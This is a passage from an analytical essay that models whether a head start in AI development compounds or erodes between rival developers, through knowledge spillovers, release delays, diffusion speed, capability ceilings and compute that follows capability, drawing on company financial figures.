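Kokotajlo expects this secrecy to become more effective. He argues that once AI does the research, fewer people will know anything worth leaking, human spies won't be able to join a workforce of AI systems, and hacking a more advanced rival will get harder. Davidson agrees that spying and hacking will decline but thinks they account for only a small part of diffusion. He thinks followers probably learned more from OpenAI selling access to its reasoning model o1 and publishing information about it.

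### Does the leader release its best models?

A leader that sells its AI also sells help with research. Parker Whitfill uses this point to question whether self-improving AI protects a lead. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

The equations can represent this if we split the returns exponent into its two parts, φ for existing knowledge and λ for extra AI researchers. Now let the follower do its research with the leader's models, which the leader releases d years after it starts using them. The follower's discoveries are

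D₂ = θ · C^λ · K₂^φ · (K₁ from d years ago)^λ

If the leader releases every model immediately, d is zero and AI accelerates both developers equally. The leader then makes R^φ times as many discoveries as the follower, where R is the ratio gap. Since φ is below 1 in the estimates discussed earlier, the gap closes even if p is above 1 and no methods leak.

If there is a release delay and growth is steady, the ratio gap settles at

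R = G^(r·d)

where r is the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), and is above 1. The follower ends up r · d years behind. With r = 1.4, the central estimate for image recognition, and a delay of three months, it is about four months behind. The leader has 1.5 times its knowledge at 3-fold yearly growth and 5 times at 100-fold.

The follower in this model can catch up but can't overtake, because the leader has GPT-8 first and can use it to start on GPT-9. In Whitfill's version the follower takes the lead, which requires some further advantage, such as extra chips bought with the money it saved.

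The argument also assumes that the leader sells full access to its best model. It could instead keep that model for its own research and sell a weaker one, or one that is good only at narrow tasks. It could also limit how much each customer uses, which would matter if running thousands of AI researchers takes a lot of computing power. In his exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo expects a leader with superhuman AI to keep the best systems and sell the second best. In 2019 he described a future in which the leading companies "go quiet" early on.

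Davidson thinks competition between American projects affects whether foreign companies can use American AI to copy American technology. If two projects are about equally advanced, each has reason to sell access to its AI, and foreign companies can then use it for copying. A single project that also develops the new technology itself has a strong incentive to forbid such use. Forethought adds that even limited openness reveals a lot. OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how performance rose with the compute used to answer, made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the outputs of a model they pay to use.

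Some developers want to limit what rivals gain. Anthropic has written that America's main task in its AI competition with China is to avoid squandering its advantage, and so not to make it easier for China to catch up. That statement is about America's position and doesn't commit Anthropic to withholding models from American rivals.

A release delay also hides how far ahead the leader is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each race or hold back, and whose capabilities create a risk of disaster if they get ahead of safety research. In one version, a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to earn profits only after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. The firms in the model learn nothing from each other, so this effect adds to that of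 weaker spillovers. The delay also costs the leader profits, because it earns nothing from a model until it deploys it.

### Does progress run out first?

The gap between two developers can grow without limit only if progress accelerates without limit, so a ceiling on progress would end the divergence. Burtsev models such a ceiling with a "recursive runway", the distance between current capability and the most that a given approach to AI can achieve. Progress feeds on itself as long as each improvement speeds up research more than the added difficulty of the next one slows it down. Near the end of the runway, difficulty rises without limit but AI's help does not, so progress always stops feeding on itself.

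Self-amplification lasts longer when the feedback is stronger. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the feedback is just strong enough to amplify itself, and Burtsev's formula implies that self-amplification starts 11 percent of the way along the runway and ends at 30 percent. With feedback five times as strong, it lasts until 87 percent. Burtsev chose these inputs for illustration, and no one has measured the length of the runway. A new type of model or training method could extend the runway, set off another burst of acceleration and let the leader pull away again.

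In the example with p = 1.2, the lead begins to widen only after knowledge has grown roughly 500-fold. If the runway is shorter than that, the lag never reverses the catching up. Even a 10,000-fold runway would leave the lead well below its original 10 percent. At p = 1.5, with the same starting growth, the reversal comes within about a year, so a short runway protects the follower much less.

Once the leader reaches the ceiling, a pure copier catches up after exactly one diffusion lag. A follower that receives only a share of discoveries may take longer, because spillovers stop soon after the leader stops making discoveries, and the follower has to find the rest itself. Gan finds a similar delay in a model where the follower closes part of the remaining gap each month. In the main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it learns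 less as the gap closes.

A temporary lead can have lasting effects if the leader uses it to gain something that rivals can't copy. Davidson argued that once software progress levels off, other countries would have almost equally good AI and could catch up during the years it takes to build robots and factories. Kokotajlo expected the software and construction stages to overlap. He thought a country six months ahead in AI could own more than half of the world's useful physical capital before the others caught up, and could then stop trading with them.

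Davidson agreed that this would be enough but doubted that the number of factories and robots could double in less than three months, as it would have to. He also pointed out that the leader would need other companies. ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could buy ASML, hack it or pay its suppliers to help build a competing machine.

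## Other ways to write the spillover, and how they change the verdict

In the additive model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's knowledge can use a leaked discovery as fully as one that has almost caught up. That is plausible for a finished recipe for training data, but less so for an idea that only an experienced research team can build on. Only new discoveries leak in this model, so a follower never learns what the leader found before the leaks began. Changing either assumption can change whether a lead closes.

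### When a rival's knowledge makes research more productive

Suppose that what leaks is insight, which helps the other developer's researchers but gives them no finished method. The rival's knowledge then multiplies a developer's own research:

growth of K₁ = θ · C^λ · K₁^p · K₂^ψ

growth of K₂ = θ · C^λ · K₂^p · K₁^ψ

Here ψ (psi) is the percentage by which a developer's discovery rate rises when its rival's knowledge rises by one percent. Each developer's K now grows only through its own discoveries.

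Dividing the first equation by the second shows that the leader makes R^(p−ψ) times as many discoveries as the follower, where R is the ratio gap. With p = 1 and ψ = 0.2, a leader with twice the follower's knowledge makes 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 times as many discoveries, which is less than twice as many, so the ratio gap shrinks. In general, the ratio gap compounds if p − ψ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

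Whether both developers speed up is a separate matter. When they are level, the growth rate of each one's knowledge is

θ · C^λ · K^(p+ψ−1)

This rises with K if p + ψ is above 1, which is the condition for joint acceleration. The table shows what remains of an initial 10 percent lead after the follower's knowledge has grown tenfold.

| p | ψ | p − ψ | p + ψ | Lead after tenfold growth | Growth near parity |
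|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.1% | slows |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.5% | accelerates |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 7.9% | accelerates |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 13% | accelerates |

With p at 0.8 and ψ at 0.4, neither developer could accelerate alone, but together they do, and the lead shrinks. This can't happen in the additive model, where leaks make an existing acceleration faster but never cause one.

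The multiplicative form helps a follower that is far behind less than the additive form does. In the additive model, the ratio gap can't settle above 1/s, because the follower receives a fixed share of everything the leader finds. In the multiplicative model, the follower has to make every discovery itself, and a leader with 100 times the follower's knowledge raises the follower's discovery rate only 2.5-fold at ψ = 0.2. If p − ψ is above 1, the gap therefore has no upper bound. At p = 2 and ψ = 0.2, a leader that starts 10 percent ahead reaches infinite knowledge when the follower's has grown only 26-fold. With an additive share of 0.2, the same leader never has more than 3.73 times the follower's knowledge.

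A diffusion lag changes the verdict less. If insights arrive six months late while knowledge grows 100-fold a year, an additive share falls to a tenth, but with ψ at 0.2 the rival's contribution falls by only 37 percent. The lag also slows both developers almost equally. The condition on p − ψ stays the same as long as the ratio gap changes little within six months.

### Own feedback minus cross feedback

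Both forms follow a general rule for two equal developers near parity. *Own feedback* is the percentage rise in a developer's yearly gain in knowledge when its own knowledge rises by one percent. *Cross feedback* is the percentage rise in that gain when its rival's knowledge rises by one percent.

Suppose the leader has 101 units and the follower 100. The leader's extra unit raises its own yearly gain by the own feedback, in percent, and the follower's by the cross feedback, so the leader's gain exceeds the follower's by the difference between the two. If that difference is more than 1 percent, the lead widens.

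Suppose instead that both developers have 101 units. Each one's yearly gain is then higher by the sum of own feedback and cross feedback, and growth accelerates if that sum is more than 1 percent. The pair's growth therefore depends on the sum of the two feedbacks, while the gap between the developers depends on own feedback minus cross feedback.

In the additive model, a developer at parity gets 1/(1 + s) of its yearly gain from its own discoveries and s/(1 + s) from its rival's. One percent more knowledge brings p percent more discoveries, so

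- own feedback is p/(1 + s),
- cross feedback is ps/(1 + s).

Own feedback and cross feedback add up to p at any s, and their difference is p(1 − s)/(1 + s). Setting the difference equal to 1 gives back the critical spillover share. At p = 1.2 and s = 0.2, own feedback is 1.0 and cross feedback is 0.2. Their difference is 0.8, which is below 1, so the gap closes, while their sum of 1.2 makes both developers accelerate.

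The rule also affects how to read the published estimates of the return to research, which describe whole fields and so capture the sum of the two feedbacks. That sum is p if spillovers are additive and p + ψ if they are multiplicative, in which case the own part is smaller than the estimate. At the central estimate of 1.24 for language models, a small lead closes in either form if cross feedback is above 0.12, about a tenth of the total. The two forms therefore give the same result for small leads once the same data have fixed the total. They still differ on large leads, and on whether a developer cut off from its rivals would keep accelerating.

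In principle, a lead could compound while both developers slow down, but only if cross feedback were negative. This would mean that one developer's success hurt the other's research, for example by drawing away its best staff. With own feedback of 0.9 and cross feedback of −0.2, the difference is 1.1 and the sum is 0.7.

### Burtsev's reproduction matrix

Burtsev derives the rule for the sum from a model of how improvements affect later research. For one developer, the model's *reproduction number* is the research productivity that a small improvement adds through better AI, divided by the productivity it removes by making the next improvement harder to find. The effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. If AI does all the research, the added productivity corresponds to λ and the lost productivity to 1 − φ in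 the earlier notation, so the reproduction number equals the return to research, r.

With several developers, the single number becomes a matrix. Each entry gives the effect of one developer's improvement on another's research, divided by how fast progress gets harder for the one that receives it. Here is a matrix with invented numbers:

| | Improvement at A | Improvement at B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on A's research | 0.8 | 0.3 |
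| Effect on B's research | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Two developers can be self-amplifying together even if neither is alone. Without exchange, an improvement at A would shrink to 0.8 of its size, then to 0.64. But if both developers improve by one unit, each gets back 0.8 units from its own improvement and 0.3 from the other's, for a total of 1.1, then 1.21. Burtsev proves, for the case without delays, that small improvements grow if the matrix's spectral radius is above 1. The spectral radius, here 1.1, is the largest factor by which the matrix can keep multiplying a set of improvements.

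The same matrix determines what happens to a lead. Burtsev doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the paper's equations. If A is one unit above the common path and B is one unit below it, A gets back 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 units and B gets back −0.5, so the distance between them halves. Burtsev measures capability as the logarithm of how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, so a difference in capability is the logarithm of a ratio gap. The ratio gap between equal developers compounds only if the own entry exceeds the cross entry by more than 1. With a cross entry of 0.3, each developer's own reproduction number would have to be above 1.3.

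When neither developer can accelerate alone, the pair is self-amplifying only if spillovers run in both directions. If A's improvements add 0.6 to B's research and B's add nothing to A's, the total leakage is the same as before, but the spectral radius is only 0.8. B benefits for a while, and then the effect dies out. Either developer can therefore end the joint acceleration by keeping its improvements from reaching the other.

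Burtsev's scenario of closed laboratories doesn't isolate the effect of a head start, because the laboratories begin with different feedback strengths. The strongest has a reproduction number of exactly 1 and the other two are below 1, so the gradual divergence in their capabilities isn't clear evidence that head starts compound. Another of these illustrative scenarios has competing blocs with weak, lopsided exchange. None of the blocs is self-amplifying alone, but their joint spectral radius is about 1.15. The blocs put in 1.5 times as much research effort as the developers in the open scenario and reach artificial general intelligence sooner, after 9.0 years instead of 9.75. They then take another 4.4 years to reach superintelligence, compared with 2.8 in the open scenario, partly because feedback takes twice as long to arrive.

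Cunningham and colleagues apply the same kind of test to a single developer whose algorithms, data and compute feed one another. They take it from work by Davidson and colleagues on innovation networks. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the feedback matrix is above 1. If the matrix instead describes the knowledge of two equal developers, with p on the diagonal and ψ off the diagonal, its largest eigenvalue is p + ψ.

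### Catch-up proportional to the gap

A follower can also learn from everything the leader knows and it doesn't, however old. In the second model of Nelson and Phelps, a follower that does no research of its own closes a fixed fraction of the gap each year:

growth of K₂ = c · (K₁ − K₂)

where c is the speed of adoption. When the leader grows steadily, the follower falls behind until the gap is large enough to make it grow equally fast. In the end, the gap as a fraction of the follower's knowledge equals the leader's growth rate divided by c. If the leader triples its knowledge every year, a continuous rate of 1.10, and c is 0.5, the gap is 2.2 times the follower's knowledge and the leader is 3.2 times as efficient. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks towards zero. In the additive model, by contrast, spillovers end when the leader stops discovering.

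Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, let the follower do research too and compare two versions of catch-up. Let g₂ be the growth rate that the follower's own research gives it:

exponential version: growth rate of K₂ = g₂ + c · (K₁/K₂ − 1)

logistic version: growth rate of K₂ = g₂ + c · (1 − K₂/K₁)

The versions look alike and give nearly the same result when the follower is close behind the leader. The table shows how much catch-up adds to the follower's yearly growth rate at c = 0.5.

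| Follower's knowledge relative to leader's | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 450% | 45% |
| 1% | 4,950% | 49.5% |

In the exponential version, a follower absorbs the same fraction of what it lacks at any distance, so it grows faster the further behind it is. In the logistic version, its ability to absorb also depends on what it already knows. Benhabib and Spiegel's reason is that distant technologies may be hard to adopt, for example because they suit an economy with different skills and equipment. Catch-up can then add at most c to the follower's growth rate, however far behind it falls.

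This limit decides whether a follower can lose contact. Suppose the leader's own research gives it a growth rate 0.3 higher than the follower's own research gives the follower. The follower settles where catch-up adds exactly 0.3:

- In the exponential version, 0.5 · (K₁/K₂ − 1) = 0.3, so the leader has 1.6 times the follower's knowledge and the follower settles at 62.5 percent of the leader's level.
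- In the logistic version, 0.5 · (1 − K₂/K₁) = 0.3, so the follower settles at 40 percent.

If the leader's advantage is 0.6, the exponential version gives 45 percent. The logistic version has no solution, because catch-up can add at most 0.5. The follower keeps growing but falls behind without limit.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) tested the two versions in an earlier draft of the chapter, using productivity growth in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They estimated a general equation with a shape parameter that is −1 in the exponential version and 1 in the logistic one. The estimate was 2.3, statistically indistinguishable from 1 and above zero at the 10 percent significance level. When they used average schooling over the period instead of schooling in 1960, the estimate was close to 1 but too uncertain to rule out zero.

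Benhabib and Spiegel's estimates also implied that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States. Twenty-seven countries were below that level, and 22 of them fell further behind over the next 35 years. Benhabib and Spiegel say this is not a formal test, and they had derived the threshold from the same 35 years of growth.

Cichy (2008), in *The modeling of technology diffusion*, finds the logistic version more realistic because some countries diverge. But in 28 mostly rich countries between 1981 and 1999, Cichy found no relation between schooling-based measures of skill and the speed of adoption. Some estimated speeds were negative, including those for Sweden and Switzerland. Evidence from countries therefore supports the idea that a distant follower can keep falling further behind, but it gives little guidance on what would make an AI developer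 good at absorbing a rival's work.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* finds the catch-up pattern in 10 of 12 AI developers, and the pattern remains after controlling for overall model strength. It can't be used to estimate c, because it may come from developers working on their weak categories rather than from diffusion.

### Catch-up when research feeds on itself

Benhabib and Spiegel take the two growth rates as given. For two AI developers with equal research compute, the leader's growth advantage comes from the lead itself and depends on p. Near parity, a leader that is 1 percent ahead has a growth rate from its own research that is (p − 1) · g percentage points higher, where g is the growth rate both would have at parity. Catch-up adds c percentage points to the follower's growth rate in both versions. A small lead therefore shrinks if

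c > (p − 1) · g

Unlike the conditions on s and ψ, this one depends on the speed of progress. At p = 1.2 and c = 0.5, a small lead shrinks if knowledge grows less than about 12-fold a year and compounds if it grows faster. At p = 1.5 with the same c, the lead would already compound at today's pace of roughly a tripling every year. As with a fixed diffusion lag, progress can become too fast for a fixed c to keep the lead shrinking, unless AI speeds up adoption as much as research.

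The two versions differ again when the lead is large. With p = 1.2 and c = 0.5 as before, consider a moment when the follower's own research is fast enough to triple its knowledge in a year. In the exponential version, a lead of any size shrinks at that moment. In the logistic version, leads below about 4.6-fold shrink and larger ones grow. So if two pairs of developers have the same research productivity and adoption speed and differ only in the size of the initial lead, one pair could end up level while the other moves ever further apart.

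In the additive and exponential forms, a follower far behind the leader can use whatever reaches it, while in the multiplicative and logistic forms, what it can use depends on what it already has. Downloading a rival's finished model fits the first pair fairly well, since the follower can run the model without understanding much about how the rival built it. Reproducing a training method from a few hints fits the multiplicative and logistic forms.

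### Gan's leader and follower

Gan combines gap-proportional diffusion with research that speeds up as AI improves. Capability is an index F that runs from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's index, F_B, grows by

growth of F_B = own research + δ · (F − F_B)

where δ (delta) is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower's own research grows with its compute and its capability. If it overtakes, diffusion stops.

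Gan doesn't tie the index to algorithmic efficiency. If each step on the index multiplied efficiency by the same factor, diffusion would follow a case of Benhabib and Spiegel's general equation that lies between their two versions. With an adoption speed of 0.5, the follower would settle at 55 percent of the leader's level when the leader's growth advantage is 0.3, and at 30 percent when it is 0.6. For any fixed growth advantage, the gap would eventually stop widening, but the follower would end up much further back than in the exponential version.

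#### Why six months can take twelve to erase

Suppose the leader halts. Gan first treats the follower's own research as a constant speed a, so the gap G shrinks by a + δ · G per month. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, while own research doesn't. If the gap is G₀ at the halt, solving the equation gives

G = (G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δt) − a/δ

after t months, and setting G to zero gives the catch-up time:

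catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, with u = δ · G₀ / a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. The original lead in months is the gap divided by the follower's speed before the halt, G₀ / (a + δ · G₀), if the follower was keeping pace. Dividing one by the other shows how much longer catching up takes than the lead suggests:

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u

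If the follower relies only on its own research, u is zero, the ratio is 1, and a six-month lead lasts six months. The ratio reaches 2 when u is about 3.9, meaning diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress. The next table shows that case, with the gap measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| Months since the leader halted | Remaining gap | Follower's speed relative to before |
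|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months and the rest in the next six. By the end, it advances only through its own research.

The twelve-month catch-up time is an input to Gan's calibration. Both it and the six-month lead come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Gan solves for the amount of diffusion that fits both figures. In the full model, where research accelerates, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan describes the inputs as scenario assumptions and notes that nobody has measured the 81 percent directly. The AI Futures Project's example allows a lead of four to eight months. If the catch-up time stays at twelve months,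 the simple formula gives a diffusion share of 94 to 58 percent across that range.

#### A leader that slows down

If the leader keeps moving at a steady speed ν (nu), the gap changes by ν − a − δ · G per month and comes to rest at

resting gap = (ν − a) / δ

A leader stays ahead forever if it is faster than the follower's own research, and eventually loses its lead if it is slower. In the constant-speed example, a leader that drops to half its old speed ends up ahead by the amount of progress it used to make in 2.2 months. It could then halt for only about 7 months, instead of 12, before the follower caught up. A leader that drops to a tenth of its old speed falls behind after about 16 months.

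The resting gap rises with ν. If the leader's research accelerates while δ stays fixed and the follower's own research is weak, diffusion needs an ever larger gap to keep up. Gan's follower is weak in this sense, since at equal capability its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed. With Gan's compute exponent of 1/2, 1.7 percent of the leader's research compute would achieve the same speed. Because this follower depends so heavily on diffusion, a halt looks safer for the leader than it would be against a rival with a serious research programme.

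#### How growing compute shortens the catch-up time

Suppose both developers stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, and the follower then resumes while the leader stays paused. The gap is the same as when the pause began, but the follower now has more compute for its own research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year at a given capability. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause. The constant-speed formula gives similar values, 8.2 and 5.1 months, if *a* doubles each year.

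Catch-up times are shorter, and fall faster, for followers that do more of their own research. Gan keeps the lead at six months and varies how the follower makes its progress:

| Follower | Catch-up time at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% diffusion | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 61% diffusion | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 41% diffusion | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
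| No diffusion, keeps pace before the halt | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| No diffusion, same compute as the leader | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

The last follower needs less than six months to catch up even at the start, because it has more compute now than the leader had when it passed the same levels. Over a two-year pause, its catch-up time falls by 72 percent, compared with 52 percent for the follower with 81 percent diffusion. In this model, extra chips speed up research but not diffusion. If AI systems running on those chips also helped the follower copy, catch-up times would fall even faster.

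In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the twelve, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. Halving diffusion adds so little because the last part of the catch-up depends mostly on the follower's own research. These figures depend much less on the overall pace of AI progress than on the assumed lead and catch-up time. When Gan doubles the time the leader needs to get from one end of the index to the other, from 18 to 36 months, and refits the model, the catch-up time after a two-year pause rises only from 5.7 to 5.8 months.

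## Unequal research compute, and compute that follows capability

In most of the earlier models, unlike Gan's, both developers have equal research compute, which isolates the effect of a head start. But a developer with more chips makes more discoveries at any given level of knowledge, and a developer with better AI models can earn the money to buy more chips.

### A fixed compute ratio

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's research compute, nothing leaks, and λ and p are both 0.5. Both start with 100 units of usable knowledge. The leader makes 10^0.5 ≈ 3.16 times as many discoveries, so it pulls ahead. But when p is below 1, percentage growth slows as knowledge rises, and this soon slows the leader more than the follower. With R as the ratio gap,

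leader's growth rate / follower's growth rate = (C₁/C₂)^λ · R^(p−1)

This is 3.16 at parity, 1.58 when the leader has four times the follower's knowledge, and exactly 1 when it has ten times as much. The gap then stops widening. In general, it settles at

R = (C₁/C₂)^(λ/(1−p))

This efficiency advantage multiplies any advantage in training compute. If the leader is ten times as efficient and also has ten times as much training compute, its models get 10 × 10 = 100 times the follower's effective compute.

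The size at which the ratio gap settles is very sensitive to p. With the same tenfold difference in compute, the gap settles at 316 if p is 0.8 and at 100,000 if p is 0.9, and it never settles if p is 1 or more.

With a steady gap, the developers don't converge to equality, but the lead doesn't compound either, since a leader that started 50 times ahead would fall back to 10 times ahead. But a gap that is still widening towards its steady level can easily look like compounding. If the follower initially discovers 50 units a year, the ratio gap is 2.1 after one year, 4.8 after five and 7.9 after twenty. An observer who saw only the first five years couldn't tell from the widening alone that it would stop.

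The lead in clock time keeps growing even after the ratio has settled. In this example, the follower takes 3.16 times as long as the leader to reach the same capability, so after 20 years it has reached the level the leader reached after 6.3 years.

### Leaks make extra compute less valuable

Now let a share s of discoveries leak in both directions, and write m for (C₁/C₂)^λ. For each discovery the follower makes, the leader makes m · R^p. Counting leaks, the leader gains m · R^p + s and the follower gains 1 + s · m · R^p. The ratio gap is steady when the leader's gain divided by the follower's equals R, which rearranges to

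m · R^p · (1 − s · R) = R − s

With s = 0.3, p = 0.5 and m = 3.16, a leader at R = 2.05 makes 4.53 discoveries for each one the follower makes. The leader gains 4.83 units while the follower gains 2.36, a ratio of 2.05, the same as R.

The table gives the ratio gap at which two developers settle when one has ten times the other's research compute and λ is 0.5.

| Spillover share | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.24 |
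|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | no limit | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

At p = 0.5, a leak of s = 0.1 removes most of the leader's efficiency advantage. At s = 0.3, the returns exponent hardly matters, because the bound of 1/s still limits the gap to 3.3, however much compute the leader has. At p = 0.5 and s = 0.3, increasing the leader's compute advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold raises the level at which its knowledge settles from 2.0 to 2.8 times the follower's, which is still below the bound.

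The critical spillover share therefore has a narrower meaning when compute is unequal. It is the threshold for closing a lead between developers with equal compute, but a developer with a tenth of the other's compute does not reach parity at any spillover share below 1.

It is also hard for a developer that knows more than its rival to stay ahead if the rival has more compute. At p = 1.24 without leaks, a head start compounds when the two have equal compute. But a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would need to be about 120 times as efficient as the rival to grow as fast. If its head start is smaller than that, the rival narrows the gap and eventually overtakes it.

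### When both developers keep adding chips

Giving both developers more compute shortens the lead, measured in months, even if they always have equal compute and nothing leaks. If λ is 0.5, research capacity, θ · C^λ, doubles every year for both when their compute quadruples every year. The leader stays ahead by a fixed amount of research, but the follower can do that research twice as fast next year as this year.

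In symbols, the follower today has the knowledge that the leader had L years ago, and the research the leader has done in those L years is worth

capacity now × (1 − 2^(−L)) / ln 2

This quantity stays constant while capacity doubles, so 1 − 2^(−L) must halve every year. For small L that means L itself halves.

| Year | Research capacity | Lead measured backward | Lead measured forward |
|---|---|---|---|
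| 0 | 1 | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 months | 2.4 months |
| 2 | 4 | 1.3 months | 1.2 months |
| 3 | 8 | 0.6 months | 0.6 months |

The first three forward figures match those in Gan's model for a follower with equal compute and no diffusion, because Gan assumes the same growth in capacity.

The follower isn't catching up in efficiency, however, since at p = 1 the ratio gap stays constant.

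OpenAI's chief financial officer gives figures that suggest how large this effect could be. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, reports that the company's compute rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, roughly a tripling every year. If two equal developers both expanded research compute at that pace and λ were 0.5, research capacity would rise 1.73-fold a year, and a short lead would lose about 42 percent of its length annually. (Friar's figures cover all of OpenAI's compute, including what it uses to serve customers.)

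If compute is unequal but grows at the same rate for both developers, and p is below 1, the follower ends up as many months behind in knowledge as it is in compute. If the leader has ten times the follower's compute and both quadruple theirs every year, the follower has as much compute as the leader had 20 months ago, and in the long run it also has the knowledge the leader had 20 months ago. The lead in months, which kept growing when compute was fixed, becomes constant.

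### When compute follows capability

So far, a developer's compute has not depended on how good its models are. Let κ (kappa) be the percentage by which a developer's research compute, relative to its rival's, rises when its relative usable knowledge rises by one percent. At κ = 1, a developer with twice its rival's knowledge has twice its compute. Then

C₁/C₂ = R^κ

and the leader makes

(C₁/C₂)^λ · R^p = R^(p + λκ)

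times as many discoveries as the follower. For the gap between them, p + λκ has replaced p, so the critical spillover share becomes

(p + λκ − 1) / (p + λκ + 1)

If p = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and κ = 1, a leader with 1 percent more knowledge makes 0.9 percent more discoveries because of that knowledge and another 0.5 percent because of the extra compute it attracts. The sum is 1.4, and the critical spillover share is 0.4 / 2.4, or one sixth. The lead compounds below that share. With equal compute, the same lead would shrink at any spillover share because p is below 1.

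If the two developers in this example divide a fixed supply of chips, each one's growth at parity still depends on p alone and slows when p is 0.9, so the two do not accelerate together. The lead grows because chips move from one developer to the other, which is a case of negative cross feedback. Without leaks, own feedback is 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 and cross feedback is −0.25, so their difference is 1.4 and their sum is 0.9.

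This also holds if the chip supply can grow. If each developer's revenue pays for newly made chips, both may speed up, but the gap still depends on p + λκ.

Even so, this kind of compounding can be slow and limited. At a spillover share of 0.1, a small lead doubles only after knowledge has grown almost 120-fold. The ratio gap can't rise above about 4.75, at which point the leader would also have about 4.75 times the compute. At the opposite extreme, in Grossman and Helpman's trade model, the slightest advantage attracts all research spending, as if κ were infinite.

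The next table shows how large κ must be for a small lead to compound when λ is 0.5.

| Returns exponent | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| p = 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| p = 1 | above 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| p = 1.24 | compounds anyway | compounds anyway | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Cunningham and colleagues' current data imply a p of roughly 0.8. At that value, a fairly weak response of compute to capability is enough if no discoveries leak. If a fifth of discoveries leak, compute has to rise more than proportionally with capability.

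### How strongly does compute respond?

No one has measured κ, but company accounts show parts of the mechanism. Friar describes it as a flywheel in which compute improves models, better models attract users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, growing at almost exactly the same rate as its compute.

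These figures don't show that κ is 1, because they follow one company in a fast-growing market, whereas κ describes how two rivals divide resources. If every developer's revenue and compute tripled each year, the same pattern would appear at κ = 0. It is also unclear whether revenue drove compute or compute drove revenue, since Friar believes that more compute would have brought more customers and revenue in those years.

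Anthropic's revenue offers some evidence about how customers respond to relative model quality. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) puts that revenue at 4.7 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026, 11.6 billion in the second and a reported 16.8 billion in the third. Quarterly growth slowed from 147 percent to 45 percent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) connects the slowdown with a period when Anthropic's models did less well in practice compared with those of rivals. If that is right, customers respond quickly to relative capability. But this is one quarter at one company, and Mowshowitz also mentions claims that demand is seasonal.

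*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* finds that usage has become more dispersed across developers while the frontier has become more crowded. This weighs against a market in which the best model gets all the usage. It doesn't show that κ is small, because usage should even out at any positive κ if capability gaps are shrinking.

Developers can obtain chips on the strength of expected revenue as well as current revenue. Anthropic spent 5.6 billion dollars on compute in the second quarter of 2026, a little under half its revenue. But Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that it has committed between 542 and 567 billion dollars to future compute and infrastructure, about eight times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Williams points out that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup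 the spending. Investors and suppliers are therefore responding to the company's expected future position, and κ could be large if a small lead today convinces them that the leader will dominate later.

Long contracts also delay the response. Some of the capacity Anthropic has ordered becomes available only between 2028 and 2031. A developer that takes the lead in 2026 may get the extra chips after it has lost the lead, and they would then help a follower.

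Compute is least likely to follow capability for developers that have other ways to pay for it. A company like Google can keep funding research from its other businesses while its models are behind. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute and have invested in it, but they also compete with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could put their own computing needs first, Forlini reports.

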